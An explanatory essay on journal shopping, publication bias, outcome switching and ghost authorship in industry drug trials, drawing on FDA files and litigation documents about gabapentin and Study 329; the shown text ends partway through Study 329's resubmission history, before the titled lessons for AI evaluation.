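# Journal shopping and selective publication in drug trials, and the lessons for AI evaluation

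## What is journal shopping, and how do trial results reach doctors?

A clinical trial tests a treatment on patients, usually by giving some of them the treatment and others a placebo or an older drug, then comparing how the groups fare. Doctors learn the results largely from medical journals. After a trial ends, someone decides whether to publish the results, when, in which journal, and which findings to put first. If a drug company paid for the trial, it often makes those decisions.

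Journal shopping means choosing a journal, or submitting to one after another, to get a favourable account of a trial published despite its weaknesses or to the sponsor's commercial advantage. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts, manages or funds the trial, and it usually holds the data. Sponsors can also shape the published record in other ways, such as leaving a whole trial unpublished, and the evidence on those is much stronger than the evidence on journal choice.

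### From protocol to prescriber

Take an invented company with a new tablet for knee pain, which it plans to compare with placebo in 400 patients over eight weeks.

The trial starts as a protocol, which sets out who will take part, what they will take and what the researchers will measure. The protocol names a primary outcome, the main measure for judging the trial, which here is pain on a 100-point scale after eight weeks. The other measures, such as walking distance and sleep, are secondary outcomes. The sponsor makes most of these choices, along with the dose and the comparison treatment. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined the protocols of 69 company trials published in *The Lancet* and judged that the sponsor had written 68 of them. Sometimes regulators decide instead. Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues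 (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, surveyed lead academic authors about their company-funded trials. Of the 80 who answered, 10 said that a drug agency had the main say on the comparison treatment or the outcomes, or the final say on the design.

Naming the outcome in advance matters because a drug that does nothing can appear to work by chance. A result is usually called statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty when the drug does nothing. With ten unrelated measures, a useless drug has a 40% probability (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of showing a significant difference, for better or worse, on at least one. A company that could choose its main measure after seeing the results could often choose one that showed a significant difference by chance.

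The sponsor enters the trial in a trial register, a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, before the first patient joins. Many leading journals have required registration as a condition of publication since 2005. The sponsor writes the entry, and listing the outcome as "pain" rather than "pain on a 100-point scale at eight weeks" leaves it more freedom to choose later which pain result to report.

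Hospital doctors then treat the patients and fill in the forms, but the data mostly go to the company or to a contract research organisation, a firm the company hires to run parts of the trial. In the *Lancet* sample, the company or its contractor entered the data without academic involvement in 52 of the 69 trials and analysed them without academic involvement in 40. Academic authors analysed the data independently in two. In 40 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, and in 24 of those it could stop the trial early for a broad range of reasons or for any reason. Someone also has to classify what happened to each patient, which leaves room for judgement. Lundh and colleagues point to antidepressant trials that recorded suicidality as "emotional lability".

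The company sets all this out in a clinical study report, its full account of the trial. Suppose the report shows that pain fell by 5 points more on the tablet than on placebo. Whether that is a lot depends on how much patients vary. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, and it lets people compare trials that used different scales. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect size is 5/20, or 0.25. Significance also depends on the number of patients. With 200 in each group, an effect size of 0.25 gives a P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing) of about 0.01, which is significant. With 50 in each group, the P value is about 0.2, which is not significant.

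The company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the tablet in the United States, and this is where it has the least freedom. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company must report all of its phase II and phase III trials, which test whether a drug works. FDA reviewers judge for themselves whether each trial was positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat placebo on the primary outcome.

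The journal article is a separate document that the FDA does not edit. The sponsor can decide whether it gets written and has a large say in what it emphasises. In 64 of the 69 *Lancet* trials, the sponsor had a co-author on the paper or an explicit right to approve, review or comment on it. Of the 69 papers, 37 acknowledged writing help from the sponsor or from people it had hired. The first author is still usually an academic. Rasmussen and colleagues found an academic first author on 196 of 200 company-funded trials in leading journals, although 173 also had company employees as authors. More recent trials look similar. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that company analysts worked on 280 of the 600 most-cited trials and were the only analysts on 125.

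None of this makes an article wrong. Most of the academics in the 2018 survey said the collaboration was beneficial. Nine reported disagreements with the company, mostly over design and reporting, and three said the company had delayed publication. But only 40% of those approached responded, and academics who had fallen out with a sponsor may have been less willing to reply.

The sponsor and authors then choose a journal. Authors often go by impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year, as a crude measure of prominence. The editor may reject the manuscript at once or send it out for peer review, in which other specialists read it and advise the editor, who makes the decision. The sponsor and authors choose how to respond to criticism and where to submit after a rejection.

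The evidence is mixed on whether peer review favours positive results. *Addressing reporting biases* (Sterne, Egger and colleagues, 2017), a handbook chapter for people who review medical evidence, describes an experiment in which journal editors sent out two versions of an invented manuscript. Among reviewers, 97% recommended the version with a positive result and 80% recommended the version that found no difference. Other studies found no link between a trial's result and its acceptance. Most unpublished studies are never submitted to a journal. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) cites a follow-up of 124 unpublished American studies, of which journals had rejected only six.

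After publication, the company can buy reprints, which are printed copies of the article, for its sales representatives to give to doctors. A doctor with a reprint has the journal's name and the authors' version of the result, and will rarely look up the protocol or the FDA's review. Turner's team therefore measured how effective a drug looked to an ordinary reader by recording the first comparison with placebo in the results section, whether or not it was the planned one.

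### Reporting bias and its forms

Reporting bias is any distortion that arises because what results show affects whether they are reported. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a town vote in which officials withhold the ballots of a tenth of the electorate, all from a district that opposes the measure, so the result is wrong even though every counted vote is genuine.

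The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication bias | Whole studies stay unpublished because of their results | A company runs four trials of a sleeping pill and publishes the two in which it beat placebo. |
| Outcome switching | The authors drop, add or re-rank planned outcomes without saying so | The knee tablet fails on pain, and the article presents sleep quality as the main measure. |
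| Location bias | The result influences how prominent a journal the study appears in | A successful inhaler trial appears in a journal with a worldwide readership, and a failed trial of the same inhaler in a small regional one. |
| Time-lag bias | Unfavourable results appear later than favourable ones | Two trials end in the same month; the good one is in print within a year and the bad one after six. |
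| Spin | Wording makes a result look better than the planned analysis supports | A blood-pressure drug does no better than placebo, and the abstract calls it "a promising option". |

Usage varies a little. Sterne and colleagues define location bias by how easily readers can get a journal and how fully the standard databases index it, which is broader than the journal's prominence. None of these terms implies bad intent. An exhausted researcher who never writes up a dull result adds to publication bias just as a marketing department does. Similarly, the Catalog of Bias quotes a definition of spin from Boutron and colleagues that covers misleading emphasis "from whatever motive".

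### Journal shopping and ordinary resubmission

Journal shopping implies a motive, which makes it hard to study. The phrase is informal, and although Sterne's chapter and the review by McGauran and colleagues each list seven types of reporting bias, neither includes it.

Journal shopping is easy to confuse with ordinary resubmission. Journals reject most of what they receive, and authors try elsewhere. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience*, a personal record of submissions between 2019 and 2023, covers 47 rejected manuscripts, 36 of which were later published. The authors abandoned nine, six of them because reviewers had found gaps or flaws in the methods that could not be fixed. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, 78% of the rejected manuscripts went on to a journal with a lower impact factor. So a company trial that appears in a modest journal after two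 rejections may have followed the same route as other research.

Journal shopping differs from ordinary resubmission in how the company handles valid criticism. Suppose reviewers at the first journal notice that the knee tablet failed on pain and that the manuscript leads with sleep. If the company puts pain back at the top and tries a second journal, that is ordinary resubmission. *Educator's Blueprint*, a guide for academic authors, recommends roughly this approach of taking in the feedback and then moving to the next journal on the list. It is journal shopping if the company instead keeps submitting the same text until it finds reviewers who miss the problem. Authors need not give way to an objection they can answer well, because reviewers make mistakes and tend to favour findings that agree with their own views.

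A sponsor can also shop without any rejection, by choosing its first journal because it expects lenient review there or because the journal's readers prescribe the drug. The test is less help here, because no reviewer has criticised the paper yet and every author wants to reach the right readers. Without evidence of the company's aims, an outsider can't really tell whether it was journal shopping.

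Evading reviewers' criticism breaks few formal rules. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, considered a paper whose reviewers were enthusiastic but raised substantive concerns. The journal rejected it but allowed a resubmission. The authors instead sent substantially the same text to a second journal, which also rejected it and invited a revision. They then revised the paper for the first journal, which accepted it. The committee members who replied called this "shopping around" for the easiest path unprofessional, but "not strictly unethical". By the test above, the authors tried to evade the criticism but ended up answering it. In another COPE case, a journal rejected a paper that read like an advertisement for the author's own equipment. The author sent it to a second journal, and a month later submitted it again with little changed but the title.

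It is unclear how often authors do this. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a blog on academic publishing, points out that nothing requires authors to revise a manuscript after a rejection. It adds that authors are said to resubmit unchanged manuscripts regularly, but the evidence is anecdotal. Some journals ask about earlier rejections. *Advances in Health Sciences Education*, for example, has authors state whether another journal has already rejected the manuscript, according to *Good news, bad news* (Norman, 2018).

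Goetze and Rehfeld argue in *Stop Gaming Peer Review* that using one journal's reviews to improve a manuscript and then submitting it to another journal with a higher impact factor violates publishing ethics. This may be unfair to the first journal's reviewers, but it is not journal shopping in the sense used here, because the criticism has been answered and readers get a better paper.

Journals normally keep rejection letters and reviews private, so outsiders can see a trial's result and where it was published, but not where the paper was submitted before. Researchers therefore mostly measure location bias, the tendency for favourable trials to appear in more prominent journals than unfavourable ones. Such a pattern could result from sponsors shopping for journals, but also from editors preferring favourable results or authors submitting disappointing results to less prominent journals.

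### What regulators' files reveal

To know what journals omit, researchers need a list of trials compiled without regard to their results. The FDA's files are close to such a list. Ladanie, Ewald and colleagues (2018), in *How to use FDA drug approval documents for evidence syntheses*, explain that companies must submit the protocols of their approval trials before the trials begin, and that FDA reviewers have access to the original data, so they can check whether they can reproduce the company's results. The agency puts its reviews online for the drugs it approves. For each trial, a researcher can look for a matching article and compare the article's main result with the planned one. The best-known studies of antidepressants used this method.

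*How to access and process FDA drug approval packages* (Turner, 2013) describes the FDA's review of the antidepressant Effexor XR, which covers three main trials. One had never appeared in a journal, and neither dose tested in it had beaten placebo significantly (P = 0.37 and 0.14). Adding that trial's data lowered the drug's effect size from 0.50 to 0.41.

The FDA's files have gaps. They are generally online only for drugs approved since 1997, and often only for the first condition each drug was approved to treat. The FDA also blacks out some passages, which in one sample of drugs from 2011 and 2012 included crucial safety information. The files are also awkward to use. For example, the Effexor XR review refers readers to a table of trials on page 110, which is in a different document. This may be why, in a survey that Ladanie and colleagues cite, only 24 of 794 evidence-review authors who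 had looked for unpublished trials had obtained anything from a health authority.

FDA reviews can expose an unpublished trial or a switched outcome, but not journal shopping, because they don't record which journals rejected a manuscript or what the journals' reviewers objected to. Companies do keep such records, and some have become public through lawsuits.

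## How do drug companies plan where and when to publish?

Much of that paperwork comes from publication planning, the trade of turning a company's trial data into journal articles and conference talks. A publication plan is the company's schedule of papers and talks on a product, with journals, dates, authors and main points. Some planners work for the drug company, but most work for agencies it hires. Planners draw up the plan and manage each paper until it is published.

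In *How big is the medical writing industry?*, Bernisson and Sismondo (2025) found 1,148 firms that offer medical writing, many of which also do publication planning. They searched LinkedIn, the web and the acknowledgements of 20,498 papers, and probably missed firms that leave few public traces. Ten drug companies had sponsored more than half of the papers. In *A portrait of commissioned literature*, Bernisson (2026) cites a 2015 proposal in which an agency offered to write and submit one main trial paper for $37,924.

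Much of what outsiders know about planners' methods comes from *Publication Planning 101* (Sismondo and Nicholson, 2009). Sismondo, a philosopher, joined the planners' professional society, the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP), and attended its 2007 annual meeting and a workshop for newcomers. The paper relies on one observer at one event and gives the speakers false initials, so readers can't check who said what. The talks are also better evidence of what planners recommend to each other than of how often companies follow those recommendations. Sismondo's later book chapter, *Ghosts in the Machine*, also covers two meetings of a rival association and a European meeting in 2017, and gives a similar account.

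### Building the plan

Companies form the planning team at different points: when early trials suggest the drug works, two years before the expected launch, at the start of phase III, or when they begin spending on commercial plans. Planners prefer to start early. One told the 2007 audience that the team should be in place "before too much data has gone unpublished". Some planners also help design the trials.

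The team first looks at what competitors have published, what is missing and which doctors the company wants to reach. It then decides on the main points that the papers should support. Senior managers can also suggest points. A company planner quoted in *Ghosts in the Machine* described a yearly exercise in which staff list the points that management would like to make and check whether the company has data on each. The data therefore limit what the papers can claim, but managers influence which questions the company uses the data to answer.

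Next come the journals. According to Sismondo and Nicholson, the best plans record each journal's audience, impact factor, rejection rate and usual delay before publication. The planners match papers to journals, fix submission dates and project publication dates. A plan for the invented knee tablet might include these entries:

| Paper | Main point | Readers and journal | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|
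| Review of knee pain treatment | Many patients get too little relief | Family doctors; a general-practice journal | 18 months before launch |
| Main trial | Less pain than placebo at eight weeks | Joint specialists; a leading specialist journal | 9 months before launch |
| Further analysis of the trial | Patients sleep better | Family doctors; a mid-ranking journal | 4 months before launch |
| Cost study | Fewer clinic visits | Hospital buyers; a health economics journal | At launch |

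A prominent journal reaches more doctors but is more likely to reject the paper, which delays publication. *Publication Planning* (Scott, 2018), an advice article by a planner, recommends sorting papers by their likely effect on medical practice. Scott advises planners to "gently" steer authors away from *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* unless the results are truly important. For an innovative study, Scott suggests approaching editors or editorial board members well before there are results, since this may lead to an invitation to submit. If a suitable journal rejects a paper of low clinical interest, the planner can recast it as a short communication for another journal. If that fails too, the sponsor may post the results in a public register instead.

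This advice could produce location bias. Scott says a negative result can be important enough for a top journal, but planners who expect most failed trials to interest few readers will send the results to smaller journals, and some may never appear in a journal. Scott's example of a paper that is hard to place in a journal is one about a drug the company has stopped developing.

Planners look for authors among "key opinion leaders", well-known specialists who influence other doctors. The paper may be nearly finished before these authors see it. One speaker in 2007 guessed that half of companies show authors only the next-to-last draft. An industry representative argued against giving authors the data because they might misinterpret it or have their own agendas. Another speaker advised sending authors specific questions about a draft to make sure they contributed something.

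The last element is timing. Speakers recommended that the number of papers peak around the launch, so that doctors already know the drug when they can first prescribe it. Papers on the earliest trials should come out first so that later ones can cite them. The totals can be large. One slide showed about 90 articles for a fictional product, and documents from lawsuits list 85 for the antidepressant sertraline and 96 for the painkiller rofecoxib, 72 of them review articles. Because peer review can upset the schedule, Scott advises planners to tell the editor the launch date and ask for help if a paper looks likely to appear too late or too early.

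### Ghost authorship

A ghost author is someone who did enough of the work to count as an author but isn't named as one on the paper. *Authorship*, an article from a network of journal editors, distinguishes ghost authorship from ghostwriting, in which the paper doesn't acknowledge a writer who did too little to count as an author. Planning makes both easier, because much of the work can happen before the company recruits an outside author.

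*Ghosts in the Machine* follows one such paper through documents from lawsuits against the drug company Wyeth. In August 2002 an agency called Parthenon finished the first draft of an article on Totelle, a hormone treatment for menopause. The draft listed its author as "to be determined". By the following April the paper had been through four drafts, and a progress report named two medical professors and a Wyeth employee as authors, with a note that someone needed to contact them. Wyeth later replaced one professor, who had formed ties with a competitor, with two Italian doctors. Sismondo found no sign in the documents that the outside authors had contributed anything. A 2004 report listed the paper as accepted by the journal *Menopause*, but it came out in *Gynecological Endocrinology*, which Parthenon published at the time. Sismondo suggests that this may explain the change of journal.

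Estimates of ghost authorship depend heavily on the definition and the method. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) compared the protocols and articles of 44 company trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 33 of them (75%), someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the paper was not named in the article. Counting people whom the article thanked but did not list as authors raises the share to 91%. Surveys of authors gave 11% and 13%, but these figures are probably too low because authors have reasons not to admit to ghost authorship. In 31 of the Danish trials, however, the missing people were statisticians. Leaving out the company's statistician is serious because it hides the company's role in the analysis, but it doesn't show that a hidden writer produced the text.

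Company staff may be named as authors more often now. They were listed on 28 of the 44 Danish trials, a smaller share than in Rasmussen's more recent sample, although that sample came only from leading journals. Papers still often leave out the agencies involved. Bernisson collected 4,784 papers from the websites of agencies and research contractors and from companies' internal lists. Only 18% acknowledged an agency and 34% listed one as an author's affiliation, so at least 48% mentioned no agency in either place. Some of those firms may have done work other than writing, so the 48% may overstate how often writing help went uncredited.

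Sismondo estimates that companies or their agents manage about 40% of journal articles on new drugs behind the scenes. The estimate rests mainly on sertraline and rofecoxib, two heavily marketed drugs whose records became public through lawsuits, and it may not hold for drugs in general.

### The planners' case

Planners argue that results come out sooner and more reliably when someone is responsible for publishing them. A presenter at one of the meetings described a survey by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in which papers managed by a planning team were submitted and published much faster than those led by investigators or the company's clinical research staff. Planners can also press for the publication of results that nobody wants to write up. When a company drops a drug and moves its staff elsewhere, Scott suggests reminding senior managers of their commitment to publish all trials.

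Professional writers can improve a paper too. A journal editor at the 2007 meeting thanked the planners for manuscripts that were better than those academics produce alone. Bernisson and Sismondo, who are critical of the trade, accept that authors may need help with English, journals' requirements and coordinating many contributors. Sismondo and Nicholson quote one agency's claim on its website that journals accepted 78% of its manuscripts on first submission. That is a high rate, given that some leading journals reject up to 95% of what they receive. But the claim is an advertisement, and the rate could reflect a cautious choice of journals as much as good writing.

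Planners also say they keep marketing staff in check. At the meeting they described marketers as people who would override scientific standards, and one said the marketing department was lucky to get a single seat on the team, which it usually kept because it was "probably paying the bill". Sismondo thought the planners were trying to be honest and produce sound science while also serving marketing departments. I see no contradiction, since a paper can report a trial accurately and still be written to help sell the drug.

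Finally, defenders of publication planning say that the authors choose the journal. At the society's 2022 meeting, planners presented a survey of 62 people who work on medical publications, about three-quarters of them at agencies or drug companies. 87% of respondents said that the authors had the final choice. Respondents ranked the quality of a journal's articles, its impact factor and similar metrics, and its reach as the most important criteria. Almost half considered the choice of journal when work on the manuscript began. A drug company sponsored the survey, which circulated through LinkedIn and professional groups, so the results mostly show how people in the trade describe their own conduct. Authors also have less control over the choice if a planner has drawn up the shortlist and an agency has written the paper to fit the first journal on it.

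### Rules and software

Publication planners follow the Good Publication Practice guidelines, first issued in 2003 and last updated in 2022 (ISMPP, *GPP 2022 Guidelines*). According to ISMPP's training slides, *Good Publication Practice for Company-Sponsored Research* (2022), companies should submit the primary and key secondary findings of every phase II and phase III trial to a peer-reviewed journal, whatever the outcome. Authors need access to the relevant data, and commercial staff must not influence the content of a paper. *Applying the Good Publication Practice 2022 Guidelines in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Hesp, Arai and colleagues, 2023) also recommends submitting the main results within 12 to 18 months. It warns against publishing "solely for commercial purposes", which still allows papers that have both a commercial and a scientific purpose.

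Following these rules would prevent much of the publication bias in company trials, but they are guidance, not law, and practice has not always matched them. According to *What Medical Writing Means To Me*, an essay by one of the people behind the first version of the rules, that version already advised writers to consult the named authors before drafting anything. Ten years later, the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt hired an agency to prepare six conference abstracts. Bernisson and Sismondo (2024), in *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions*, found that five already had titles and none had a listed author, although the contract required the agency to take direction from authors. Mallinckrodt has denied all wrongdoing (Fierce Pharma, *'A smorgasbord of tactics'*).

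Software now helps with choosing a journal, and two-thirds of the people in the 2022 survey knew of and used such tools. *Publish well in anesthesiology*, a German guide for researchers, explains that the simpler ones compare a paper's title, abstract or keywords with journal profiles and suggest the closest matches. *Optimizing Publication Planning for Impact* (Mutygullina, Areia and Arjona Saz) summarises a May 2025 discussion among staff from Roche, Novo Nordisk and other companies, hosted by the data firm Digital Science. They considered AI that would go further and predict whether a journal will accept a paper and how far the paper will spread. They said this use of AI was still at an early stage. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has since added a section on AI to its recommendations, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026).

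Accurately predicting which journals will accept a paper would save honest authors months of waiting. It could also help a sponsor find a lenient journal on the first try, leaving no rejections or critical reviews for anyone to discover.

### Inferring intent from a plan

A publication plan is good evidence that a company intended to publish certain papers in certain journals by certain dates. It may also show the company's reasons, if it links a paper to a product launch or a sales message. But a ranked list of journals alone is not a sign of journal shopping. *Educator's Blueprint* recommends that academics with no product to sell also draw up a tiered list, weighing acceptance rates, readership and speed.

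Innocent wording in planners' documents doesn't prove much either. Speakers at the 2007 meeting reminded planners to be careful about what they wrote down, because lawsuits could make it public. One recommended saying "communication points" instead of "messages", which critics associate with marketing.

Knowing when a company chose a journal is more informative. If it chose a leading journal before it knew a trial's result and switched to an obscure one after the drug failed, the result probably influenced the choice. Keeping to the original plan would count in the company's favour. Even a switch might reflect an honest judgement that fewer readers would now be interested. Messages in which staff explain their choice of journal would be better evidence of the company's motive. Lawsuits have made internal documents on journal choice public in a few cases, including those of the epilepsy drug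 gabapentin and an antidepressant trial known as Study 329.

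## What do internal company documents show about choosing journals?

Both sets of internal documents became public because people sued the companies. Consumers and health insurers accused Pfizer of fraud in selling gabapentin (Neurontin), an epilepsy drug. Plaintiffs in a class action accused GlaxoSmithKline of misrepresenting paroxetine (Paxil or Seroxat), an antidepressant the company had tested on adolescents in Study 329. In each case the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained thousands of pages of emails, memos, drafts and reviewers' comments.

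The two cases can show what some companies did and why, but not how common it was, because the companies that get sued aren't a representative sample. People sue over the drugs that seem to have done the most harm, and a company that chooses its journals innocently will rarely have to hand over its emails.

Most of the people who analysed the papers also had ties to the plaintiffs. The main study of the gabapentin files has five authors. Three were lawyers at a firm that was suing Pfizer, one was an expert witness against the company, and the lawyers had paid the fifth to assist that witness. A law firm also paid two of the main analysts of the Study 329 files to study them, though not to write their articles. These people had reasons to look for damaging material. Their interpretations therefore need more caution than their quotations, which readers can check because the analysts published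 the documents they quoted.

### Gabapentin's publication strategy

The FDA approved gabapentin in 1993 as an add-on treatment for adults with epilepsy. American doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer generally may not advertise off-label uses, but it may give doctors journal articles about them if the articles are not false or misleading. A published trial can therefore help promote an off-label use.

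*Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) examines more than 20,000 pages of documents from Pfizer and from Parke-Davis, which sold gabapentin before Pfizer acquired Parke-Davis in 2000. It covers four off-label uses: preventing migraine, bipolar disorder, nerve pain, and pain from tissue injury. Before running trials for each use, the company prepared a "marketing assessment" that compared two ways of increasing sales. It could seek FDA approval for the new use (an "indication strategy") or run trials in order to publish them and so encourage off-label prescribing (a "publication strategy").

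The assessments for migraine, bipolar disorder and nerve pain all recommended the publication strategy. The July 1996 migraine assessment explained that an application for approval would come too close to the end of the patent, so it recommended running studies only for publication and publishing the results "if positive".

Those two words are some of the strongest evidence in the files. Many companies have publication plans, which can include failed trials, but this assessment made publication depend on the result before the trials had begun. Of the 21 company trials that Vedula's team identified, eight never appeared in print, including all six on pain from tissue injury.

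A lot of money depended on off-label use. *Expert Report of John Abramson, MD*, written for the plaintiffs, cites company figures showing that epilepsy accounted for 83% of gabapentin use in early 1996 and 6.5% in September 2001. Over roughly the same period, the number of American patients taking the drug rose from 430,000 to almost 6 million. Vedula and colleagues say no one can establish how much of this growth the articles caused, because the company also promoted the drug in other ways.

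### 115 journals and 80 conferences

Pfizer set up a committee to carry out the publication plan. The committee and a medical writing agency, Medical Action Communications, worked from a list of key messages based on the drug's branding guide. Under the written procedure for papers from Pfizer's foreign affiliates, the agency drafted the article and sent it to the authors for approval, and the committee checked that it agreed with "current product messages".

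By late November 2001 the committee also had profiles of 115 journals and 80 conferences in 11 medical specialties. The journal profiles included the details publication planners usually collect, plus each journal's circulation and its readers' countries. The profiles alone don't show where the company wanted any particular trial to appear.

Vedula and colleagues had internal documents for 12 published trials, and compared each trial's results with the circulation of the journal that published it. Trials whose articles reported a statistically significant main result were generally in journals with higher circulations. Three trials had failed on the main outcome in the protocol but reported a significant main outcome in the article, and these were in journals with middling circulations.

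This pattern is only weak evidence that the company steered failed trials towards small journals. It rests on just 12 trials, and the study doesn't test whether it could be due to chance. Five of the 12 had already been published by the time of the November 2001 profiles, so the profiles can't have guided the choice of journal for those five. Vedula and colleagues also point out that the journals' own selection may have contributed to the pattern. They quote no message in which anyone proposes a small journal because a trial had failed.

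The one favourable trial whose path between journals is traced doesn't fit the pattern. Trial 945-306 tested gabapentin for several kinds of nerve pain, and the company's marketing staff counted it as a success. Its authors first sent it to the *BMJ*, which had a circulation of 115,000 in the company's list. Reviewers there were concerned about "badging", in the context of company employees among the authors. The trial came out in 2002 in *Pain*, which had a circulation of 7,660, about a fifteenth of the *BMJ*'s.

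It isn't clear whether this was journal shopping, partly because the published account doesn't settle whether the company dealt with the reviewers' concern before trying again. *Pain* is an obvious place for a trial about pain, and authors rejected by a general journal usually do try a specialist one. However, the article in *Pain* didn't mention the medical writers who had worked on it. The evidence of spin is better. In emails with the subject line "spinning Serpell" (Serpell was the trial's lead investigator), staff discussed a poster comparing five studies, two of which made the overall picture look bad. One employee asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs".

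### The trial that marketing staff wanted to hold back

The files show much more about trial 945-224, which compared three doses of gabapentin with placebo in people with painful nerve damage from diabetes. The trial ended in September 1999, and the company's internal report, dated February 2000, showed no significant benefit on the primary outcome.

Marketing staff then discussed whether and when to publish the trial. In one email, the sender insisted that nobody submit it anywhere until the company knew when two British trials with more favourable results would appear, so that those would come out first. A senior marketing manager wrote that marketing had no interest in seeing the paper published "because it is negative!!!" but added that it would be great to publish by the end of 2004, in time for the launch of pregabalin, Pfizer's newer drug. By then, a disappointing result for the older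 drug would presumably do less damage, or even help.

The authors submitted the paper to *Diabetic Medicine* in March 2002, two years after the internal report, and to *Diabetologia* that October. Both journals rejected it. Reviewers at both criticised the methods, noted that the result disagreed with other gabapentin trials, and raised concerns about company bias.

These rejections helped keep a negative trial out of print, but the company had also delayed the first submission, which outsiders who knew only of the rejections might miss. By then, the company had another article under way. In November 2001, four months before *Diabetic Medicine* received the trial, Medical Action Communications had drafted a review called "Gabapentin Dosing for Neuropathic Pain". Its key messages included the drug's "excellent safety and tolerability record" and doses of up to 3,600 mg a day. Abramson notes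 that, according to the label the FDA approved in 2002 for nerve pain after shingles, doses above 1,800 mg had shown no additional benefit.

The review appeared in *Clinical Therapeutics* in January 2003, without mentioning the agency. It pooled trial 224 with four other company trials and concluded that gabapentin worked for nerve pain overall. The review gave the failed trial's results in a table and described their significance in the text, so a careful reader could see that the trial had failed. But the trial had no article of its own, and its results reached readers only alongside those of four others that made the drug look better. Both British trials had appeared in print first, as the marketing staff had wanted.

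The company also delayed publishing a Scandinavian trial, 945-271, which tested the drug for nerve pain after surgery or injury. Pfizer knew by September 2001 that the result was not significant. One email included a proposal to "maximize the time interval" between this paper and the one on trial 224, apparently so that doctors would not see two failures in quick succession. The lead investigator was keen to publish, but the full results did not appear until August 2008. Two other trials that had failed on their planned primary outcomes were published more than three years after their internal reports.

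Staff said in the emails that they wanted to delay papers because of the effect on sales, which proves a commercial motive for the timing. Vedula and colleagues say they can't be certain that the delays and spin they found resulted directly from the discussions they read, but for trial 224 the discussions and the delay match closely. On the choice of journals, the files prove only that the company prepared for it in detail and with marketing in mind.

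Pfizer disputed the conclusions of an earlier analysis of documents from the same litigation, according to the news report *Review Pfizer drug study reports misleading*. The company paid $430 million in 2004 to settle a case over promoting gabapentin for unapproved uses, and in 2010 it lost a case brought by a health insurer, with damages of $142 million, according to Science News' *Published clinical trials shown to be misleading*.

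### Study 329: from two primary outcomes to eight

Study 329 is a better-documented case of a single paper moving from journal to journal. Academic psychiatrists led by Martin Keller of Brown University proposed the trial, and SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline in 2000, paid for it. The trial compared paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, and placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression over eight weeks.

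The protocol named two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression severity. One was the average change in score. The other was the proportion of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell to 8 or below, or by at least half. There were also six secondary outcomes. In October 1997, the company unblinded the data, revealing to analysts which patients had taken which drug. Paroxetine did not significantly outperform placebo on any of the eight outcomes.

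A company position paper from October 1998 discussed what to do about Study 329 and another trial that had failed. One target was to manage the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The company planned to present the positive data from Study 329 at a conference in Paris and prepare a full article. *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) reports that the company hired an agency, Scientific Therapeutics Information, which had offered to produce the manuscript for $17,250. Under the contract, only the company would review the first draft, and most of the authors would not see the paper until the fourth, though some of them commented earlier.

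Sally Laden of the agency wrote the first draft from the company's synopsis of its clinical study report. The report clearly distinguished two primary outcomes from the rest, but the draft listed eight, and paroxetine beat placebo on four of them. She later testified that listing eight "may have been my interpretation of the data", and could not say why the number had changed. A company statistician objected that the claim was misleading. The next versions replaced "primary" with "depression-related" and kept the list.

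Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, compared the protocol with the article that eventually appeared. The eight outcomes in its main results table were these:

| Outcome in the published article | In the protocol? | P value against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton score of 8 or below | No, except as part of the definition of response | 0.02 |
| Response (score of 8 or below, or halved) | Yes, primary | 0.11 |
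| Depressed mood item of the Hamilton scale | No | 0.001 |
| Depressed mood item of a second scale | No | 0.05 |
| Doctor's rating of "much" or "very much" improved | No | 0.02 |
| Depression section of the second scale | Yes, secondary | 0.07 |
| Average doctor's rating | Yes, secondary | 0.09 |
| Change in total Hamilton score | Yes, primary | 0.13 |

Paroxetine beat placebo on four outcomes that were not in the protocol, but on none of the four protocol outcomes. The company and authors had tried at least 19 extra outcomes, and with that many, a few are likely to favor the drug by chance.

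### From *JAMA* to a child psychiatry journal

Keller submitted the paper to *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, in early August 1999, and the journal rejected it that autumn. John Nardo, a retired academic who later helped to reanalyse the trial, describes the reviewers' comments in *the lesson of Study 329* on his blog 1boringoldman (2012). The reviewers pointed out that placebo patients had improved a great deal, that the differences between groups were small or absent, and that paroxetine had caused a significant number of serious side effects. The rejection letter suggested trying the *Archives of General Psychiatry*.

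The company and the authors planned to send the paper to the *American Journal of Psychiatry* next. On 7 December 1999 Laden sent a memo to James McCafferty, a senior scientist at SmithKline Beecham, setting out what they had agreed with Keller and two other authors. Laden and McCafferty would summarise the reviewers' comments, and the authors would approve a revision before it was submitted. Laden called resubmission "our top priority". They were under some time pressure, since the company promised in a newsletter dated the next day that the paper would be published in the first quarter of 2000.

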